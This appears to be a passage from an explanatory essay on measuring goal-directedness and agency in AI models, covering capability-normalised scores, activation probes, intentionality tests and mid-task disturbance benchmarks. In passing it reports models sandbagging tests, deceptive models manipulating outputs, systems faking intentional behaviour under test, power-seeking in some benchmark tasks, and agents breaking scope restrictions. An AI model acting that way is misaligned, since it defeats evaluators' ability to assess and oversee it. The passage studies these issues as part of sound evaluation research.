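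Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

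The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on it because they did about as well as expected from their results on the separate subtasks. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower.

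The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Everitt and colleagues also tested whether models would start again when a 15-block tower they were building fell partway through. The models' tendency to rebuild matched the earlier ranking except among the Gemini models, but these were three of the eight models tested.

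Motivational prompts had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below the level predicted from its measured abilities.

### When the capability estimate is wrong

The corridor shows how much the score depends on R_c. Suppose a coin flip decides where the reward goes, and a walker's performance is 1 if it finishes at the reward and 0 otherwise. A walker that moves at random succeeds a fifth of the time. A walker that can see the reward can always succeed, and one that can't will succeed at most half the time.

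| Walker | GD if the tester assumes it can see the reward | GD if the tester assumes it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Undefined | Undefined |
| Robot | 0.38 | 1 |
| Planner | 1 | 2.67 |
| Instructed walker | 0.38 | 1 |
| Random walker | 0 | 0 |

The ball has no moves to choose, so the formula divides zero by zero. The planner's score of 2.67 is a sign that the tester has underestimated the planner's abilities. The robot's score of 1 is more troubling. This score is correct because the robot can't see the reward, even though the robot also ignores it. The measure therefore shows how much of its ability a system uses if we already accept that the system is trying, but it can't establish that the system has a goal.

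Testers estimate a language model's capability from other tests, and the model may not try hard in those either. If the second model in the tower example estimated single heights carelessly, the tester might conclude that it could average only 16.5 cm and give it a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. This is plausible if a model is lazy, but not if it sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on tests. A model that sandbagged equally on short and long tasks would look fully goal-directed.

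The formula can also err the other way, by counting it as a lack of goal-directedness when a model is good at each step but doesn't see how the steps fit together. The researchers found from the logs that models nearly always had the right plan, though in three of the tasks they needed a nudge to realise that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also excluded runs that went on too long, usually more than about 100 steps. This probably made some of the smaller models look more goal-directed than they were, since wandering off without finishing is one way of not pursuing a goal.

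The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block once could be pursuing a different goal effectively. *GDM paper* also points out that the method needs tasks that split cleanly into parts, and that the best models had almost reached the maximum score by early 2025. Measuring today's much stronger models would require harder tasks.

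### Reading agency from a model's activations

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency inside the network, partly because a deceptive model could manipulate its outputs. They want a measure that is independent of intelligence, and choose three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
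- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking for guidance.
- Goal persistence is whether it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

For each dimension, a developer would train linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's activations that detect a property. One probe would measure the level of agency, and another would supply a direction v for changing it. The system would replace the activations h with h + αv, adjusting α until the measured level reached a target between −1 and 1. An α of 1 would shift the measured level by one standard deviation on a set of calibration tasks. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders" and suggest that regulators could use them to set limits for particular industries.

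The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the three dimensions have usable directions inside a network. Training the probes would also require examples labelled as more or less persistent. If the labels came from behaviour, the probes would have the same faults as the behavioural test.

Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to identify, from gpt-oss-20b's activations, what was in each cell of the grid the model was navigating. On 11 by 11 grids, the network was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The linear probe's lower accuracy is a concern for the sliders, which depend on linear probes.

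The researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. A behavioural test would count these moves against the model's goal-directedness, even though the model may have been wrong about where things were. But an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, since two of the four directions often lead toward the goal. The model's moves also agreed with the true grid slightly more often than with the decoded one, so the decoded map is at best a rough picture of the model's beliefs.

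Activations also contained some information about future moves. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% before. Substituting activations from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it at every layer at once. A slider that acts on a few selected layers may therefore give an accurate reading without affecting the model's choices.

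### The Functional Intentionality Test

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that needs no access to a system's internals. Its criteria come from law and philosophy, where people have to infer intent from conduct. The evaluator gives the system a whole-number score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
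| Purpose | Only reacts | Keeps robust goals across contexts |
| Foresight | Anticipates nothing | Reliably forecasts several possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Directs itself across contexts |
| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks immediately | Persists despite adversarial or very noisy disturbances |
| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Reasons consistently across contexts |

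The average of the five gives an "intentionality level". An average below 1 is level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 start at averages of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that developers keep each system at a level suited to its use, such as 1 or 2, by limiting its memory, planning or freedom to start tasks. The test therefore applies to the model and its scaffold together.

They work through only one example, a hypothetical contract-drafting assistant, and give it a score of about 3.0. They describe the test as a proposal that has not yet been validated, and leave the tasks and the training of human scorers to future work. They also warn that a system could imitate intentional behaviour during the test.

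Systems with the same average can differ in important ways. A system that scores 0 on volition and 4 on the other four dimensions averages 3.2, which puts it at level 3. A system that scores 4 on one dimension and 3 on the other four has the same average and level, though the first system never acts unless prompted. Foresight and coherence also depend heavily on skill, so a more capable system will tend to reach a higher level even if it is no more inclined to pursue goals. The separate scores would be more useful to a developer than the level.

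### What evaluators measure in practice

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected existing measures into a public compendium. They sort them into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. The Functional Intentionality Test is one entry under goal-directed behaviour. Most of the others are simpler:

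- The goal completion rate is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes.
- The human intervention rate is how often a supervisor has to step in.
- Fault robustness is the agent's accuracy when tools fail, divided by its accuracy when they work, up to a maximum of 1.
- Multi-step task resilience is the percentage of all multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from an error by itself.

Resilience in this sense can be higher for an agent that makes more mistakes. An agent that makes errors in 10 tasks out of 100 and recovers in all 10 scores 10%. One that makes errors in 60 and recovers in 30 scores 30%. Dividing the number of recoveries by the number of tasks with errors would give 100% and 50%, the order most people would expect.

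Completion rates and the length of tasks a model can complete both measure capability more than agency, because success depends on skill as well as on pursuing the goal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares models' success rates with how long each task takes a human expert. In its 2025 results, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists, models almost always succeeded on tasks that took experts less than about four minutes. Those figures are out of date, but such results are still hard to interpret. If a model fails three hours into a task, we can't tell from the task's length whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the goal. Hardly anyone would call a compiler an agent, even though it can do in minutes a translation that would take a person years.

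Lassiter and Bent also include an argument by Feng and colleagues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give a system regardless of its capability. The same model could ask for approval before every step or work alone until it finished. Feng and colleagues therefore grade autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch it.

Some evaluators now measure propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, separately from capabilities. More capability is usually better, but a propensity such as caution can be too weak or too strong for a task, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper limit. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks with and without restrictions on what they could touch. Across models, capability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1% and agents kept to the restrictions in 34.4%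 to 86.7% of runs, but more capable models did not always keep to them more often.

Other tests look for particular goals that nobody assigned. In *SysAdmin* (2026), seven frontier models did 2,800 tasks in total, and an AI judge found signs of power-seeking in 1.82% of them. A model could still score 0 on this test while relentlessly pursuing its assigned goal.

### Disturbing an agent in mid-task

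A tester can learn more about persistence by disturbing an agent partway through a task, as in a convergence test. Several groups did this with language-model agents in the second half of 2026. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which evaluators placed agents in 2,250 desktop states where something had already gone wrong. The best result for noticing the error was 44%.

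Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents that operate a computer can undo a mistake. Comparing screenshots isn't enough, because a hidden settings file may have changed while the screen looks the same. Their method uses the agent's own successful runs:

1. Record a run in which the agent completes the task, and replay its actions several times. Keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
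2. Return to a point in the middle of the run, and take further actions that lead the task astray.
3. Give the agent a limited number of steps to recover.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. Count the recovery as successful if they still complete the task and the screen matched the earlier one.

Agents rarely recovered when they carried on from the error. A separate recovery procedure with a description of the earlier state raised the success rate more than tenfold. The agents therefore had much of the necessary skill but didn't use it unprompted. The models that measured each block only once behaved similarly.

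However, this test requires the agent to return to its old path. An agent that found a different way to finish the task from the wrong state would fail. The planner in the corridor would also fail, since after a push it heads for the reward and not for the cell it was pushed from. A better test of goal-directedness would count any route to the goal.

The tester should also compare each agent with its own undisturbed performance. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) counts a model as having recovered from a fault if it reaches the same end state as in its own run without the fault. This avoids counting a model as failing to recover when it couldn't have done the task anyway. Everitt and colleagues divide by capability for much the same reason. But agreement between the end states of undisturbed runs was only 63.3% overall, so a recovery rate near that figure would be about as good as one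 could expect.

The timing of the disturbance matters too. *UndoBench* (2026) has 36 scenarios with faults before, during and after a change to an outside system. If the connection fails just after a payment goes through, an agent that tries again will pay twice. Persistence can therefore look the same as carelessness unless the tester checks the consequences.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) includes situations where every route to the goal is blocked and the agent should stop and ask for help. It uses these only for training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for recognising that a task is impossible. Under that scoring, an agent that keeps trying would do no worse than one that stops.

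Other tests interrupt the agent with a new request. In *IHBench*, Smola and Tang (2026) interrupted 27 configurations of voice models during structured tasks such as customer service calls. They scored separately whether the model dealt with the interruption and whether it resumed the task properly, and found that recovery quality was largely distinct from what another voice benchmark measured. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) applies a similar test to navigation, where an agent must carry out an inserted task and then resume its original route from wherever it ends up.

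None of these disturbances changes the original goal, so a system like the robot in the corridor could pass tests that use them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of moving the reward is changing the instruction. A good agent should resist disturbances to its work but change course when its user wants something else. The Functional Intentionality Test could penalise a good agent for changing course, because it gives a lower score for purpose to systems that adopt whichever goal appeared most recently.

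Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises the request. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more withdrawn or outdated information. Eight models also gave fewer fully correct solutions in these conversations than when they received the final request in a single message. On another set of tasks, keeping an explicit list of the current requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Models therefore seem to follow old instructions at least partly because they lose track of what the user wants, and a tester should rule this out before concluding that a model is holding on to a goal.
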